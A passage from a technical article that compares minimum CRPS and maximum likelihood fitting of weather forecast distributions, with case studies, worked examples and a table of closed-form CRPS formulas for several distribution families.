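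Such intervals depend on the assumptions behind the likelihood. Jewson and colleagues assumed that forecast errors are uncorrelated in time, and left removing this assumption to further work. Correlation between stations can cause larger errors. In the example with 100 stations, the true standard error of a common bias is 5.5 times the one calculated from the curvature. The theory also fails when a true coefficient lies on the edge of its range, as the EMOS coefficient d does when the spread carries no information. The formula B/(nA²) gives standard errors for a CRPS fit too, but a statistician has to estimate A and B separately. The same formula gives a likelihood fit standard errors that remain valid if the assumed distribution family is wrong.

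Likelihood also provides a standard way to decide whether to add a coefficient. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) penalizes each parameter, so an extra coefficient must raise the total log-likelihood by more than 1. If the true spread varies by a fraction v of its average, a model whose spread follows the ensemble gains about v² in log-likelihood per case over a model with constant spread. Over 365 independent days, a variation of 5% gains only 0.9, which is too little to justify the extra coefficient, while 20% gains 14.6. A fixed threshold cannot work for the CRPS, because the size of its differences depends on the unit of measurement.

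The density is usually simple to compute as well. For a normal distribution, the log score needs only a square and a logarithm, while the CRPS also needs the distribution function. Software has reduced this advantage: the scoringRules package computes the CRPS for more than twenty families, with exact derivatives for the normal, logistic and Student's t distributions, including truncated and censored versions. Jordan and colleagues add that the log score extends easily to forecasts of several variables at once, whereas formulas for the corresponding generalisation of the CRPS are harder to find.

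A forecaster can use different scores for fitting and for checking. In the package's weather example, Jordan and colleagues corrected an 11-member ensemble of three-day precipitation totals for Innsbruck. They fitted three censored distributions by maximum likelihood to data up to November 2004, then compared the forecasts from 2005 onwards by CRPS. All three improved substantially on the raw ensemble.

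### Consistency when every case has its own distribution

Textbook theory usually assumes that all observations come from the same distribution, but in EMOS they don't. Bücher, Segers and Staud (2025), in *Consistency of M-estimators for non-identically distributed data*, proved consistency for this setting. They treat the predictors, here the ensemble statistics, as fixed numbers and the observations as independent draws whose distributions depend on the predictors.

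Their theorem covers any strictly proper score under a few conditions:

- The coefficients lie in a closed and bounded set.
- The predictors settle into a stable long-run distribution.
- Different coefficients give different forecasts for a share of cases that does not vanish.
- The scores do not vary too wildly, which the proof needs for its law of large numbers.

The two methods differ in the last condition. For the CRPS, the condition holds if the forecast distributions have a moment of order slightly above two, with a common bound. For maximum likelihood, the hardest part of the condition holds if the density is bounded above. Gaussian EMOS satisfies both requirements if the coefficients and ensemble values are bounded and the variance cannot approach zero.

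The difference matters for heavy-tailed families. With the generalised extreme value distribution (GEV), the range of possible outcomes depends on the parameters, so the likelihood can be zero at some observations. Bücher and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood is consistent in regressions of this kind for shape parameters above −1, and they knew of no earlier formal proof. Their moment condition for the CRPS holds for a GEV only if the shape is below ½, although a weaker form of consistency needs only a shape below 1. These results show that the estimates converge but not how fast, and they assume independence and the right family.

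*Proper-Score Observation-Driven Filters* (Livieri and Palmari, 2026) extends the theory of efficiency to estimates that change over time. It studies filters that track quantities such as the volatility of daily financial returns, adjusting the estimate after each observation in proportion to the derivative of a score. If the adjustments are uncorrelated with the random changes in volatility, a filter's tracking efficiency is the squared correlation between its adjustments and the derivative of the true log density. In models where only the scale varies, this equals the efficiency of the ordinary estimator based on the same score. For normal data, a filter based on the Gaussian CRPS would therefore also have an efficiency of 0.81.

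### The reply from the CRPS side

These efficiency figures all assume that the distributional family is correct, and defenders of the CRPS object that it never exactly is. A very small departure from the family can make minimum CRPS the more efficient method. Consider again the sample in which 1% of errors are misses of five standard deviations and the rest are standard normal. The variance of the estimated spread, divided by the square of the value that each method converges to, is 1.25/n for maximum likelihood and 0.66/n for minimum CRPS, compared with 0.50/n and 0.62/n for purely normal data. The two methods are equally efficient when about one case in 900 is such a miss. The pressure data from 2000 that Gneiting and colleagues used average 157 observations a day, so seven such misses in a 40-day training window would have been enough to reach that point.

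Livieri and Palmari found a more extreme version of the problem in their filters. Under the log score of a normal distribution, one very large return pushes the estimated variance far too high, and the estimate takes many steps to come back down. If the returns follow a Student's t distribution with four or fewer degrees of freedom, the long-run mean squared error of the log variance is infinite.

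A CRPS estimate with low variance can still be wrong. Efficiency measures the scatter around the value a method converges to, and if the assumed family is wrong, that value can be far from the truth. In one of Livieri and Palmari's examples, the returns follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, while a CRPS filter assumes six. The filter is nearly efficient around the value it converges to, but that value is only about 63% of the true variance.

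How much weight the reply deserves also depends on the size of the training set. With 30 independent cases from one station, the standard error of the estimated spread is about 13% of its value under maximum likelihood and 14% under minimum CRPS, even if the data are exactly normal. Errors of that size can hide a moderate mismatch between the assumed family and the data. With thousands of cases, the sampling error largely disappears for both methods, and the remaining difference between them comes from the assumed family.

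## What each method does when the assumed distribution is wrong

When the assumed family does not contain the true distribution, the two methods generally converge to different members of the family as the sample grows, because each finds the member closest to the truth under a different measure of distance.

When the assumed family doesn't include the true distribution, maximum likelihood estimates converge under mild conditions to the parameters of the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, as *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* (2026) notes. Statisticians call these parameters pseudo-true. Minimum CRPS estimation converges to the member whose distribution function F has the smallest integrated squared difference from the true distribution function G, ∫ (F − G)² dx.

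The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the ratio of the true and fitted densities, which can be very large in the tails, where both densities are tiny. The CRPS measure depends on the difference between the two distribution functions, which is always small in the far tail because both functions are close to 0 or 1 there.

### A normal distribution fitted to logistic data

The logistic distribution is similar to the normal but has heavier tails. With a scale of 1, its density is e^(−y)/(1 + e^(−y))² and its standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81. Suppose forecast errors follow this distribution and a statistician fits a normal distribution centred on zero.

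Maximum likelihood matches the variance of the data, so σ = 1.81. The condition for minimum CRPS, that φ(y/σ) must average 1/(2√π), is the same as

average of exp(−y²/2σ²) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707

At the likelihood fit's σ of 1.81, the left side is 0.73, so the CRPS fit must have a smaller σ. The solution is 1.70, so the likelihood fit is 7% wider.

At y = 10, the logistic density is about 820 times the density of the maximum likelihood fit, but the two distribution functions differ by less than 0.0001. An observation that far out therefore affects the maximum likelihood fit but hardly changes the minimum CRPS fit. The share of observations inside each central interval shows the effect on the forecast probabilities most clearly.

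| Nominal level | Maximum likelihood, σ = 1.81 | Minimum CRPS, σ = 1.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| 66⅔% | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 97.5% |

The likelihood fit gives prediction intervals that are too wide in the centre, about right at the 90% level and too narrow beyond that. The CRPS fit gives intervals that are nearly right in the centre but already too narrow at 90%. The 2005 temperature forecasts follow this pattern, with the 66⅔% intervals covering 72.7% of observations under the likelihood fit and 68.6% under the CRPS fit.

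All of this barely affects the average scores. The expected CRPS is exactly 1 for the true logistic distribution, about 1.0005 for the CRPS fit and about 1.0015 for the likelihood fit. The expected log score is 2 for the true distribution, 2.014 for the likelihood fit and 2.019 for the CRPS fit.

### The cost of being too wide or too narrow

*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect narrower fits from the CRPS. When everything else about the forecast is right, the CRPS penalizes a forecast that is too wide by any factor more than one that is too narrow by the same factor, for every family of distributions.

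If a forecast's spread matches the truth, doubling it raises the expected CRPS exactly twice as much as halving it. The increase is the distance ∫ (F − G)² dx between the forecast F and the truth G, which doesn't change if F and G are swapped. A forecast with spread 2σ is therefore as far from a truth with spread σ as a forecast with spread σ is from a truth with spread 2σ. Halving the width of both distributions in that second pair gives a forecast with spread σ/2 and a truth with spread σ, and it halves the distance because the CRPS is in the units of the observation.

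The log score, by contrast, usually penalizes a forecast that is too narrow more than one that is too wide by the same factor. For a normal distribution, halving the standard deviation worsens the expected log score by 0.81, while doubling it worsens the score by 0.32. Buchweitz and colleagues prove the same asymmetry for several other scale families, including the exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma. But the penalty is symmetric for the Cauchy distribution, and the asymmetry is reversed for the inverse gamma.

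The result also held for 30 climate models, tested on monthly maximum temperatures in the northern summer from 1950 to 2014 at 3,055 grid points. Each model's distribution was first shifted to the observed mean. Where it was too wide by some factor, it was then made too narrow by the same factor, and vice versa. For all 30 models, turning the wide distributions into narrow ones improved the CRPS measure of distance, and turning the narrow ones into wide ones improved the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

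These results concern errors of equal size within the correct family. They suggest, but do not prove, that minimum CRPS estimation tends to give a narrower distribution than maximum likelihood when the assumed family is wrong.

### Whether each fit wins on its own score

Each method should at least do best on new data by the score it minimises. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* with simulated financial returns. They generated returns with Student's t errors and fitted a model that wrongly assumed normal errors and a simpler pattern of changing variance. After each fit they forecast the next value, then averaged the scores over 5,000 forecasts.

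When the t distribution had three degrees of freedom, and so very heavy tails, the likelihood fit had the better log score (2.335 against 2.452) and the CRPS fit had the better CRPS (1.233 against 1.248). With 30 degrees of freedom, where the t distribution is almost normal, the log scores were 2.532 and 2.535 and the CRPS values were equal to three decimals. So the choice of score matters more the further the assumed distribution is from the true one.

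The rule failed in one variant, where Martin and colleagues fixed the model's mean at zero and the likelihood fit no longer had the best log score. Fits that targeted only one tail of the distribution did slightly better, at 2.329 against 2.335 in the case with three degrees of freedom. The model was too rigid for the different scores to produce usefully different fits. Fitting with the score that matches the user's needs is therefore a sensible default, but it doesn't help when the model is too rigid.

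### Temperature forecasts at 11 stations

Gebetsberger and colleagues made the most direct comparison on weather data. They used temperatures from 11 stations in Austria, Germany, Italy and Switzerland between 2011 and 2016, with forecasts from the 50-member ECMWF ensemble for every third hour from 6 to 96 hours ahead. This gave them 581,076 pairs of forecasts and observations.

They fitted a separate regression for each station and lead time. Two stations had no observations at night, which left 311 regressions. In each one, the location of the predictive distribution depended on the ensemble mean and the time of year, and the logarithm of its scale depended on the logarithm of the ensemble's standard deviation. They fitted every regression with normal, logistic and Student's t distributions, using both maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS for each. For the t distribution, they also estimated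 the degrees of freedom, which control how heavy its tails are.

The tests used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts and forecasts each part with a model fitted to the other nine. Each model was therefore fitted to about 1,700 cases, far more than a 40-day window at one station provides.

At an Alpine station, Innsbruck, the raw ensemble was too cold, because the weather model does not resolve the valleys well, and it was also underdispersed. With the normal distribution, the two methods gave visibly different corrections:

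- Minimum CRPS gave narrower 90% intervals at every lead time.
- At some lead times the likelihood intervals contained more than 90% of the observations and the CRPS intervals fewer.
- In the PIT histogram for forecasts 24 hours ahead, the likelihood fit had a hump in the middle. The CRPS fit had a smaller hump, but it had taller peaks at the two ends.

With the t distribution, the two methods gave almost the same intervals and nearly flat histograms. The estimated tails at this station were heaviest at night and close to normal during the day.

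Across all stations and lead times, the heavier-tailed families usually beat the normal distribution. The table gives the share of the 311 regressions in which they beat a normal distribution fitted by the same method.

| Family and method | Better CRPS than the normal | Better log score than the normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, minimum CRPS | 59% | 84% |
| Logistic, maximum likelihood | 76% | 82% |
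| Student's t, minimum CRPS | 80% | 93% |
| Student's t, maximum likelihood | 86% | 97% |

Changing the distribution family improved the CRPS of the maximum likelihood fits more often than that of the minimum CRPS fits, as one would expect if the wrong family had harmed the likelihood fits more. Switching from the normal to the logistic distribution brought most of the improvement in the mean scores, and going on to the t distribution added little.

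For 18-hour forecasts at all stations together, the t distribution's tails were too heavy, while the logistic distribution was almost perfectly calibrated. Gebetsberger and colleagues suggest that using a single value for the degrees of freedom may be too simple, since the right value could vary with the season.

The two methods' estimates of the tails also differed more than the histograms suggest. The median estimate of the degrees of freedom was about 9 under maximum likelihood and 11 under minimum CRPS, and the upper quartiles were 14 and 21. The CRPS is so insensitive to the far tail that distributions with quite different tail weights get almost the same score.

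### The simulation and the shapes it produced

The true distribution of real temperatures is unknown, so Gebetsberger and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated data that resembled the forecasts for Innsbruck. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew 5,000 pairs of ensemble means and standard deviations, then drew an observation for each pair from a logistic distribution with known coefficients.

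When fitting a logistic distribution, both methods recovered all four coefficients on average, and the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less. When fitting a normal distribution, both still found the right location and the right dependence on the ensemble's spread, but they overestimated the intercept of the scale formula, whose true value was 0.9. Maximum likelihood overestimated it more than minimum CRPS did.

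The worked example above predicts these intercepts. The formula is for the logarithm of the scale, so a normal distribution that is 1.81 times the logistic scale adds ln 1.81 to the intercept, giving 1.50. The CRPS factor of 1.70 gives 1.43. (The 2018 study multiplies 0.9 by 1.8 instead and arrives at 1.62, which overlooks the logarithm.)

Increasing the number of cases from 5,000 to 50,000 eliminated the difference between the two methods for the logistic distribution. It did not improve the normal fits, where the difference remained and the PIT histograms had a clear W shape.

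The W appears because the normal distribution's tails are too light. In the worked example, a histogram with 20 bars would have a height of 1 throughout if the forecast were calibrated. With the CRPS fit, the outermost bars have a height of 1.15, the next ones in have 0.88, and the middle ones have 1.06. With the likelihood fit, the heights are 0.96, 0.82 and 1.13. The normal distribution gives too little probability to the far tails and the centre, so too many observations fall there, and it gives too much to the shoulders in between. As at Innsbruck, the CRPS fit has the taller ends and the likelihood fit has the taller middle.

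Gebetsberger and colleagues also tested the reverse case, fitting a logistic distribution to observations drawn from a normal one. The histogram was M-shaped, with too few observations at the ends and in the centre and too many in between. The two methods again differed most in the tails. A family with heavier tails is worth trying when the histogram is W-shaped, and one with lighter tails when it is M-shaped.

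Gebetsberger and colleagues concluded that neither method is better in general. The CRPS fit gave sharper forecasts but was less well calibrated in the tails, so its coverage was better only for some intervals. *Minimum CRPS vs. maximum likelihood* (2018), their online summary of the study, is slightly more favorable to the CRPS. It describes the CRPS fit at Innsbruck as reasonably well calibrated and somewhat more robust when the assumed tails are too light. Both descriptions fit the worked example, where the CRPS fit is better for ordinary days but understates the chance of a large forecast error by more than the likelihood fit does.

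### Disagreement as a warning

If both methods converge to the same answer when the model is right, a persistent gap between them means that the model is wrong. *Invariance Principles for Dependent Processes Indexed by Besov Classes* (2016) describes the test that Hausman introduced in 1978, which applies this idea in econometrics. The test compares two estimators that should agree under the assumed model, and their difference has a known distribution around zero if the model is right.

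To apply the idea here, we need to know how large a gap chance alone can produce between the two estimates. Because maximum likelihood is efficient, the variance of the gap is the difference between the variances of the two estimates. For the σ of independent normal data, this variance is 0.119σ²/n, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.345σ/√n.

With the roughly 1,700 cases behind each regression in the 2018 study, the standard error of the gap is 0.8% of σ. Logistic errors would cause a 7% gap, which is about eight times as large and would be unmistakable. With 40 cases from one station, the standard error is 5.5%, and a forecaster can conclude almost nothing from the same gap. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error only with more than 100 independent cases. Fits that pool many stations have more cases, but their errors are correlated, so the formula understates the role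 of chance.

A gap between the two estimates also doesn't show what is wrong with the model. Suppose the errors are exactly normal, with a standard deviation of 1 K on half the days and 2 K on the other half, but the model assumes a constant spread. Maximum likelihood gives σ = 1.58 K and minimum CRPS gives 1.46 K, an 8% gap similar to the one in the logistic case. A heavier-tailed family would close most of the gap, but adding a predictor that distinguishes the two kinds of day would be better.

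A wrong formula for the mean can also make the two methods' estimates differ. Suppose that the coast and the mountain valley again have known spreads of 1 K and 4 K, and that the raw forecasts are unbiased on the coast and 1 K too cold in the valley. If the model allows only one correction for both, maximum likelihood adds 0.06 K and minimum CRPS adds 0.2 K. Minimum CRPS adds more because it gives extra weight to uncertain cases. Bolin and Wallin's *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* describes this effect. Neither correction suits both places, and the difference remains however much data is used.

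The 2018 study covers only temperature and only symmetric distributions, so its advice about W and M shapes may not apply to other variables or to skewed distributions. With skewed data, the two methods also give different centres. If the data follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the likelihood fit of a normal distribution has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The CRPS fit has a mean of about 0.85 and a standard deviation of about 0.79, so the likelihood fit is 27% wider. A normal distribution would be a poor choice for data this skewed, but rainfall and wind speed are skewed enough to cause a milder version of the problem.

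Agreement between the maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimates of σ is weak evidence that the model is right, because the two can also agree when the distribution is not normal. The PIT histogram is a better check of the distribution's shape, and a gap between the estimates is most useful as a quick first warning.

### Penalising the width directly

Neural networks now do much of this kind of fitting, and most of them minimise the CRPS with an assumed normal distribution for temperature. Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, changed the quantity that the network minimises in order to get narrower forecasts. Their version is

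CRPS + α × (width of the central prediction interval)

with α = 0.006 and an interval at the 96.2% level, the nominal coverage of the range of a 51-member ensemble. They trained five networks on ECMWF temperature forecasts for 122 stations in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands in 2017, once with the penalty and once without, and tested them on 2018. The networks differ in their inputs and in how they divide the training data.

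| Network | Change in interval width | Coverage without → with penalty | Test CRPS without → with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for all stations and lead times | −12.5% | 93.6% → 91.4% | 1.0198 → 0.9931 |
| The same, with more inputs | −10.1% | 94.4% → 92.2% | 0.9485 → 0.9429 |
| One for each lead time | −8.2% | 94.1% → 92.2% | 0.9645 → 0.9642 |
| Refitted daily on the last 40 days | −10.0% | 96.2% → 94.5% | 1.0092 → 1.0036 |
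| One for each station | −8.6% | 93.6% → 91.7% | 0.9570 → 0.9563 |

The intervals became 8% to 12% narrower, and the CRPS improved slightly in all five cases. The root-mean-square error of the predictive mean also fell a little. Baran and Mihalina argue that the penalty caused this by pushing the network toward a more accurate mean. They acknowledge the small loss of coverage and propose looking for settings that avoid it.

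Most of the narrowing, however, would happen without any improvement in the mean, because the penalised score is no longer proper. For a normal distribution the penalty is about 0.025σ, and if the true errors are exactly normal, the expected total is lowest when the stated σ is 8.3% too small. At that σ, the expected CRPS is only about 0.2% worse than the best possible, and the coverage of the 96.2% interval falls to 94.2%. The five networks lost between 1.7 and 2.2 points of coverage, close to the predicted 2.0. Only the network that refits daily was calibrated at this level before the penalty, which took it below the nominal coverage. The other four were already too narrow, and the penalty reduced their coverage further.

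The width penalty seems to have improved CRPS slightly, partly by helping training find better parameters. It cannot lower the best CRPS that a network can reach, but in four of the five cases the penalised network also had a lower CRPS on the training data than the unpenalised one. Training without the penalty had therefore not found the minimum CRPS in those cases.

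## Distributions whose CRPS has an exact formula

A better-fitting family removes most of the disagreement between the two methods, but minimum CRPS estimation also needs a family whose CRPS can be computed quickly. The 2005 pressure fits pooled about 6,300 cases and had eight coefficients. Suppose an optimiser finds the slope by moving each coefficient slightly up and then down, which takes 16 evaluations of the mean score, and needs 50 steps to reach the minimum. One day's fit then requires about 5 million CRPS values, or 500 million evaluations of the predictive distribution function if each CRPS is integrated numerically at 100 points. Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, warned that numerical integration can make such a fit computationally intractable, and derived a formula for the CRPS of his rainfall distribution.

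### Deriving the normal formula

The shortest derivation starts from the average-distance form of the CRPS, E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, with X and X′ drawn independently from the forecast. For a normal forecast, write X = μ + σZ, where Z is standard normal, and let z = (y − μ)/σ. Then σ comes out as a common factor:

CRPS = σ { E|Z − z| − ½E|Z − Z′| }

Outcomes below z contribute zΦ(z) + φ(z) to the first expectation. The φ(z) appears because tφ(t) is minus the derivative of φ(t), so its integral up to z is −φ(z). Outcomes above z contribute φ(z) − z[1 − Φ(z)] in the same way. Adding the two gives

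E|Z − z| = z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z)

In the second expectation, Z − Z′ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so it has the same distribution as √2 Z. Setting z = 0 in the line above gives E|Z| = 2φ(0) = √(2/π), so E|Z − Z′| = 2/√π. Subtracting half of this, 1/√π, from the first expectation and multiplying by σ gives the formula from the first section.

### What other families need

The same steps work for any distribution with a finite mean. Splitting E|X − y| at the observation gives

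CRPS = y[2F(y) − 1] + E[X] − 2M(y) − ½E|X − X′|

Here M(y) is the partial mean, the part of E[X] that comes from outcomes up to y. A family has a closed-form CRPS if standard functions can express both its partial mean and the average distance between two draws.

The partial mean is often easy to compute, because multiplying a density by x can give a multiple of another density in the same family. For the log-normal distribution, this multiplication shifts μ to μ + σ², so M(y) is the mean times a normal distribution function. For the gamma distribution, it raises the shape parameter by one. The average distance between two draws is usually harder to compute. For a family with only a location and a scale, it is a constant times the scale, but if the family also has a shape parameter, the factor multiplying the scale depends on the shape.

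Weather variables with a lower limit need one more step. Censoring at zero, the usual choice for rain, moves all the probability below zero onto zero itself. The censored distribution function is then 0 below zero and unchanged above it, so the CRPS integral loses only its lower part. For an observation y ≥ 0,

CRPS(censored) = CRPS(original) − ∫ F(x)² dx, over x < 0

Truncation at zero, the usual choice for wind speed, discards the probability below zero and rescales the rest. If g = F(0) is the discarded probability, the new distribution function is (F − g)/(1 − g), and the CRPS formula gains a factor of 1/(1 − g)².

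### The families in the order of their formulas

Grimit and colleagues derived the formula for mixtures of normals in 2006, a year after the formula for a single normal. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) produces such mixtures for temperature. The formula contains a double sum over the components, so a mixture of 50 normals needs 2,500 terms. Gneiting and colleagues published the truncated normal formula, also in 2006, in work on forecasting wind at a wind farm. *Predicting Inflation* (2010) gave the formula for the two-piece normal, which has a different spread on each side of its peak.

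Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir gave exact CRPS formulas for the two standard distributions for extremes in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*. Scheuerer then adapted one of these distributions to rain. In 2015, formulas followed for the log-normal and gamma distributions, used for wind speed, and for the censored shifted gamma, used for rain. The censored shifted gamma is a gamma distribution shifted to the left and censored at zero, which gives dry days a nonzero probability. Baran and Lerch (2017) could therefore use an exact CRPS to fit every single-family model in their comparison of wind and rain forecasts, *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*.

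*Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (2015) reported that nobody had published a formula for the CRPS of Student's t distribution, and computed it by numerical integration. By 2018 the scoringRules package included a formula for it, along with the logistic formula, which is the shortest of all.

In the table, F is the distribution function at the observation, Γ is the gamma function and B the beta function. Γₗ(a, x) is the lower incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(a−1)e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γᵤ is the upper one, from x to infinity. Fₖ is the distribution function of a gamma variable with shape k and scale 1. The last column gives the CRPS at y = 1 for testing code. These test values use μ = 0, σ = 1 and ξ = ½ where they apply. Other settings appear beside the formula.

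| Distribution | Typical use | Formula known | CRPS | Value at y = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Temperature, pressure | 2005 | σ{z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π} | 0.602 |
| Mixture of normals | Temperature (BMA) | 2006 | Σᵢ wᵢA(y − μᵢ, σᵢ²) − ½ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢwⱼA(μᵢ − μⱼ, σᵢ² + σⱼ²), with A(m, s²) = m[2Φ(m/s) − 1] + 2sφ(m/s) | 0.600 (equal weights, means −1 and 1) |
| Normal truncated at zero | Wind speed | 2006 | (σ/p²){zp[2Φ(z) + p − 2] + 2pφ(z) − Φ(√2 μ/σ)/√π}, with p = Φ(μ/σ) | 0.205 |
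| GEV | Wind gusts | 2012 | Given in the next subsection | 0.472 |
| Generalised Pareto | Excess over a high threshold | 2012 | σ{z − 2[1 − (1 − F)^(1−ξ)]/(1 − ξ) + 1/(2 − ξ)} | 0.333 |
| GEV censored at zero | Rain | 2013 | GEV formula + (μ − σ/ξ)p₀² + (σ/ξ)2^ξ Γᵤ(1 − ξ, −2 ln p₀), with p₀ = F(0) | 0.430 |
| Log-normal | Wind speed | 2015 | y(2F − 1) − 2e^(μ+σ²/2)[Φ((ln y − μ)/σ − σ) + Φ(σ/√2) − 1] | 0.267 |
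| Gamma | Wind speed | 2015 | θ{x[2Fₖ(x) − 1] − k[2Fₖ₊₁(x) − 1] − 1/B(½, k)}, with x = y/θ | 0.457 (k = 2, θ = 1) |
| Censored shifted gamma | Rain | 2015 | Gamma formula with x = (y + δ)/θ, minus θ{cFₖ(c)² − kFₖ₊₁(c)² − F₂ₖ₊₁(2c)/B(½, k)}, with c = δ/θ | 0.315 (k = 2, θ = δ = 1) |
| Logistic | Temperature | By 2018 | σ{z − 2 ln F − 1} | 0.627 |
| Student's t | Temperature | By 2018 | σ{z(2F − 1) + 2f(z)(ν + z²)/(ν − 1) − 2√ν B(½, ν − ½)/[(ν − 1)B(½, ν/2)²]}, with f the standard t density | 0.604 (ν = 5) |
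| GEV truncated at zero | Wind speed | 2020 | (y − μ + σ/ξ)(2F₀ − 1) + σ{2(1 − g)Γₗ(1 − ξ, −ln F) + 2gΓₗ(1 − ξ, −ln g) − 2^ξ Γₗ(1 − ξ, −2 ln g)}/[ξ(1 − g)²], with g = F(0) and F₀ = (F − g)/(1 − g) | 0.457 |

The appendix to Jordan and colleagues' paper gives the formulas for the package's other families.

Anyone copying a formula from a preprint should test it first. The mixture formula in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* has an extra factor of 1/K in front of the first sum, where K is the number of components. With this factor, a mixture of two identical components doesn't reproduce the normal formula, as it should. In the preprint of *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, one step of the GEV derivation lacks a factor of σ/ξ, but the final result is correct.

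LeDuc (2026), in *The Continuous Rank Probability Score of a Generalized Beta-Prime Distribution*, derived an exact formula for a four-parameter family that economists use to model incomes. The family includes the Singh–Maddala and Dagum distributions, which previously had no formula. The formula uses hypergeometric functions, which are infinite series that a computer must sum. For 15 sets of parameters, its values differed from simulations of 40 million draws by 0.004% to 0.19%. The largest difference occurred for a Dagum distribution with infinite variance, where averages of random draws converge slowly. The formula's value for that distribution, 0.42008, agrees with direct integration, so the error lies in the simulation.

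### The GEV formula and its numerical trouble

The GEV describes the largest value in a block of observations, such as the strongest gust of a day. Its distribution function is

F(y) = exp{ −(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ) }

wherever 1 + ξz is positive. A positive shape ξ gives a heavy upper tail, and a negative one gives an upper limit. At ξ = 0 the function becomes exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel distribution. For any other shape below 1, the CRPS is

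CRPS = (y − μ + σ/ξ)(2F − 1) − (σ/ξ) { 2^ξ Γ(1 − ξ) − 2Γₗ(1 − ξ, −ln F) }

Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir derived it from the quantile function Q(τ), which gives the value that the forecast exceeds with probability 1 − τ. The general formula above can be written as

CRPS = y[2F(y) − 1] − 2∫₀¹ τQ(τ) dτ + 2∫ Q(τ) dτ, with the last integral from F(y) to 1

The GEV quantile function is Q(τ) = μ − σ/ξ + (σ/ξ)(−ln τ)^(−ξ). With the substitution t = −ln τ, the first integral becomes that of t^(−ξ)e^(−2t), which equals 2^(ξ−1)Γ(1 − ξ). The second becomes the integral of t^(−ξ)e^(−t) from 0 to −ln F, which is an incomplete gamma function.

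The derivation also shows why the shape must stay below 1. The function t^(−ξ) has a finite integral near t = 0 only if ξ < 1, which is also the condition for the GEV to have a finite mean. The fitting program has to enforce this limit because an optimiser may otherwise try shapes above it. Scheuerer allowed shapes between −0.278 and 1, where the mean is finite and the distribution is skewed to the right. His program would have returned twice the last valid score for any trial value outside that range, but this never happened in his fits.

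The incomplete gamma function is easy to compute. As Scheuerer noted, it is the gamma function times the distribution function of a gamma variable, and ordinary statistical software provides both. Differentiating with respect to ξ is harder because ξ appears in the first argument of Γₗ, so the exact derivative requires another special function.

Another problem arises near ξ = 0, where both terms of the formula become large because they contain σ/ξ, and they nearly cancel. With μ = 0, σ = 1, ξ = 0.001 and y = 0, the first term is −264.24 and the second contributes +264.56, giving a score of 0.32. At ξ = 10⁻¹² the terms are a billion times larger. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so rounding affects the fourth decimal place of the score. An optimiser that estimates slopes from differences between nearly equal scores can fail at much larger values of ξ.

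At exactly ξ = 0 there is a separate formula:

CRPS = σ { γ − ln 2 − z − 2Ei(ln F) }

where γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant and Ei is the exponential integral. This has its own weakness. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir warned that the usual series for Ei may fail when F is very small, and used a library routine instead. For an observation four scale units below μ, the terms of the series alternate in sign and reach about 5 × 10²⁰, while their sum is practically zero.

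Scheuerer avoided both problems with linear interpolation. He chose a small number ε and, for any shape between −ε and ε, took a weighted average of the scores at the two ends:

CRPS(ξ) ≈ [(ε − ξ)/(2ε)] CRPS(−ε) + [(ε + ξ)/(2ε)] CRPS(ε)

The error shrinks with the square of ε. In the example with y = 0 and ε = 0.01, the score at ξ = 0 is off by 0.00001, and the terms that cancel are no larger than about 26. The approximation is therefore more accurate than a fit requires.

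Every day for a year, Scheuerer used the formula to fit six parameters to 30 days of rainfall forecasts for all German rain gauges. He started each fit from the previous day's values and let BFGS take a single step. Compared with a complete minimisation, the parameters changed more smoothly from day to day and the forecasts verified slightly better. Thirty days of rainfall data are evidently so noisy that finding the exact minimum of the training score is not worth the effort.

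### Removing negative wind speeds

A GEV can fit strong winds well, but it gives some probability to wind speeds below zero. Baran, Szokol and Szabó (2020), in *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model*, avoided this by truncating the GEV at zero and derived the last formula in the table. They compared the truncated GEV with three older families on wind forecasts from the University of Washington's eight-member ensemble, an 11-member Hungarian ensemble, and the ECMWF ensemble at German stations. The table gives the mean CRPS in metres per second.

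| Forecast | Washington | Hungary | ECMWF, Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw ensemble | 1.353 | 0.803 | 1.263 |
| Truncated normal | 1.114 | 0.738 | 1.045 |
| Log-normal | 1.114 | 0.741 | 1.037 |
| GEV | 1.100 | 0.737 | 1.034 |
| Truncated GEV | 1.099 | 0.736 | 1.031 |

Post-processing with any of the four families improved on the raw ensemble by far more than the families differed from one another. The truncated GEV had the lowest score in all three data sets, but its lead over the ordinary GEV was at most 0.3%. Part of that lead could come from the estimation method, because Baran and colleagues fitted the ordinary GEV by maximum likelihood and the other three families by minimum CRPS.

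The better reason for truncation is that wind speeds can't be negative. In the Hungarian data, the ordinary GEV gave negative speeds an average probability of only 0.33%, but the probability was 9.46% for one forecast. A user calculating expected wind power from such a forecast would have to decide how to handle the negative speeds.

### Exact gradients and neural networks

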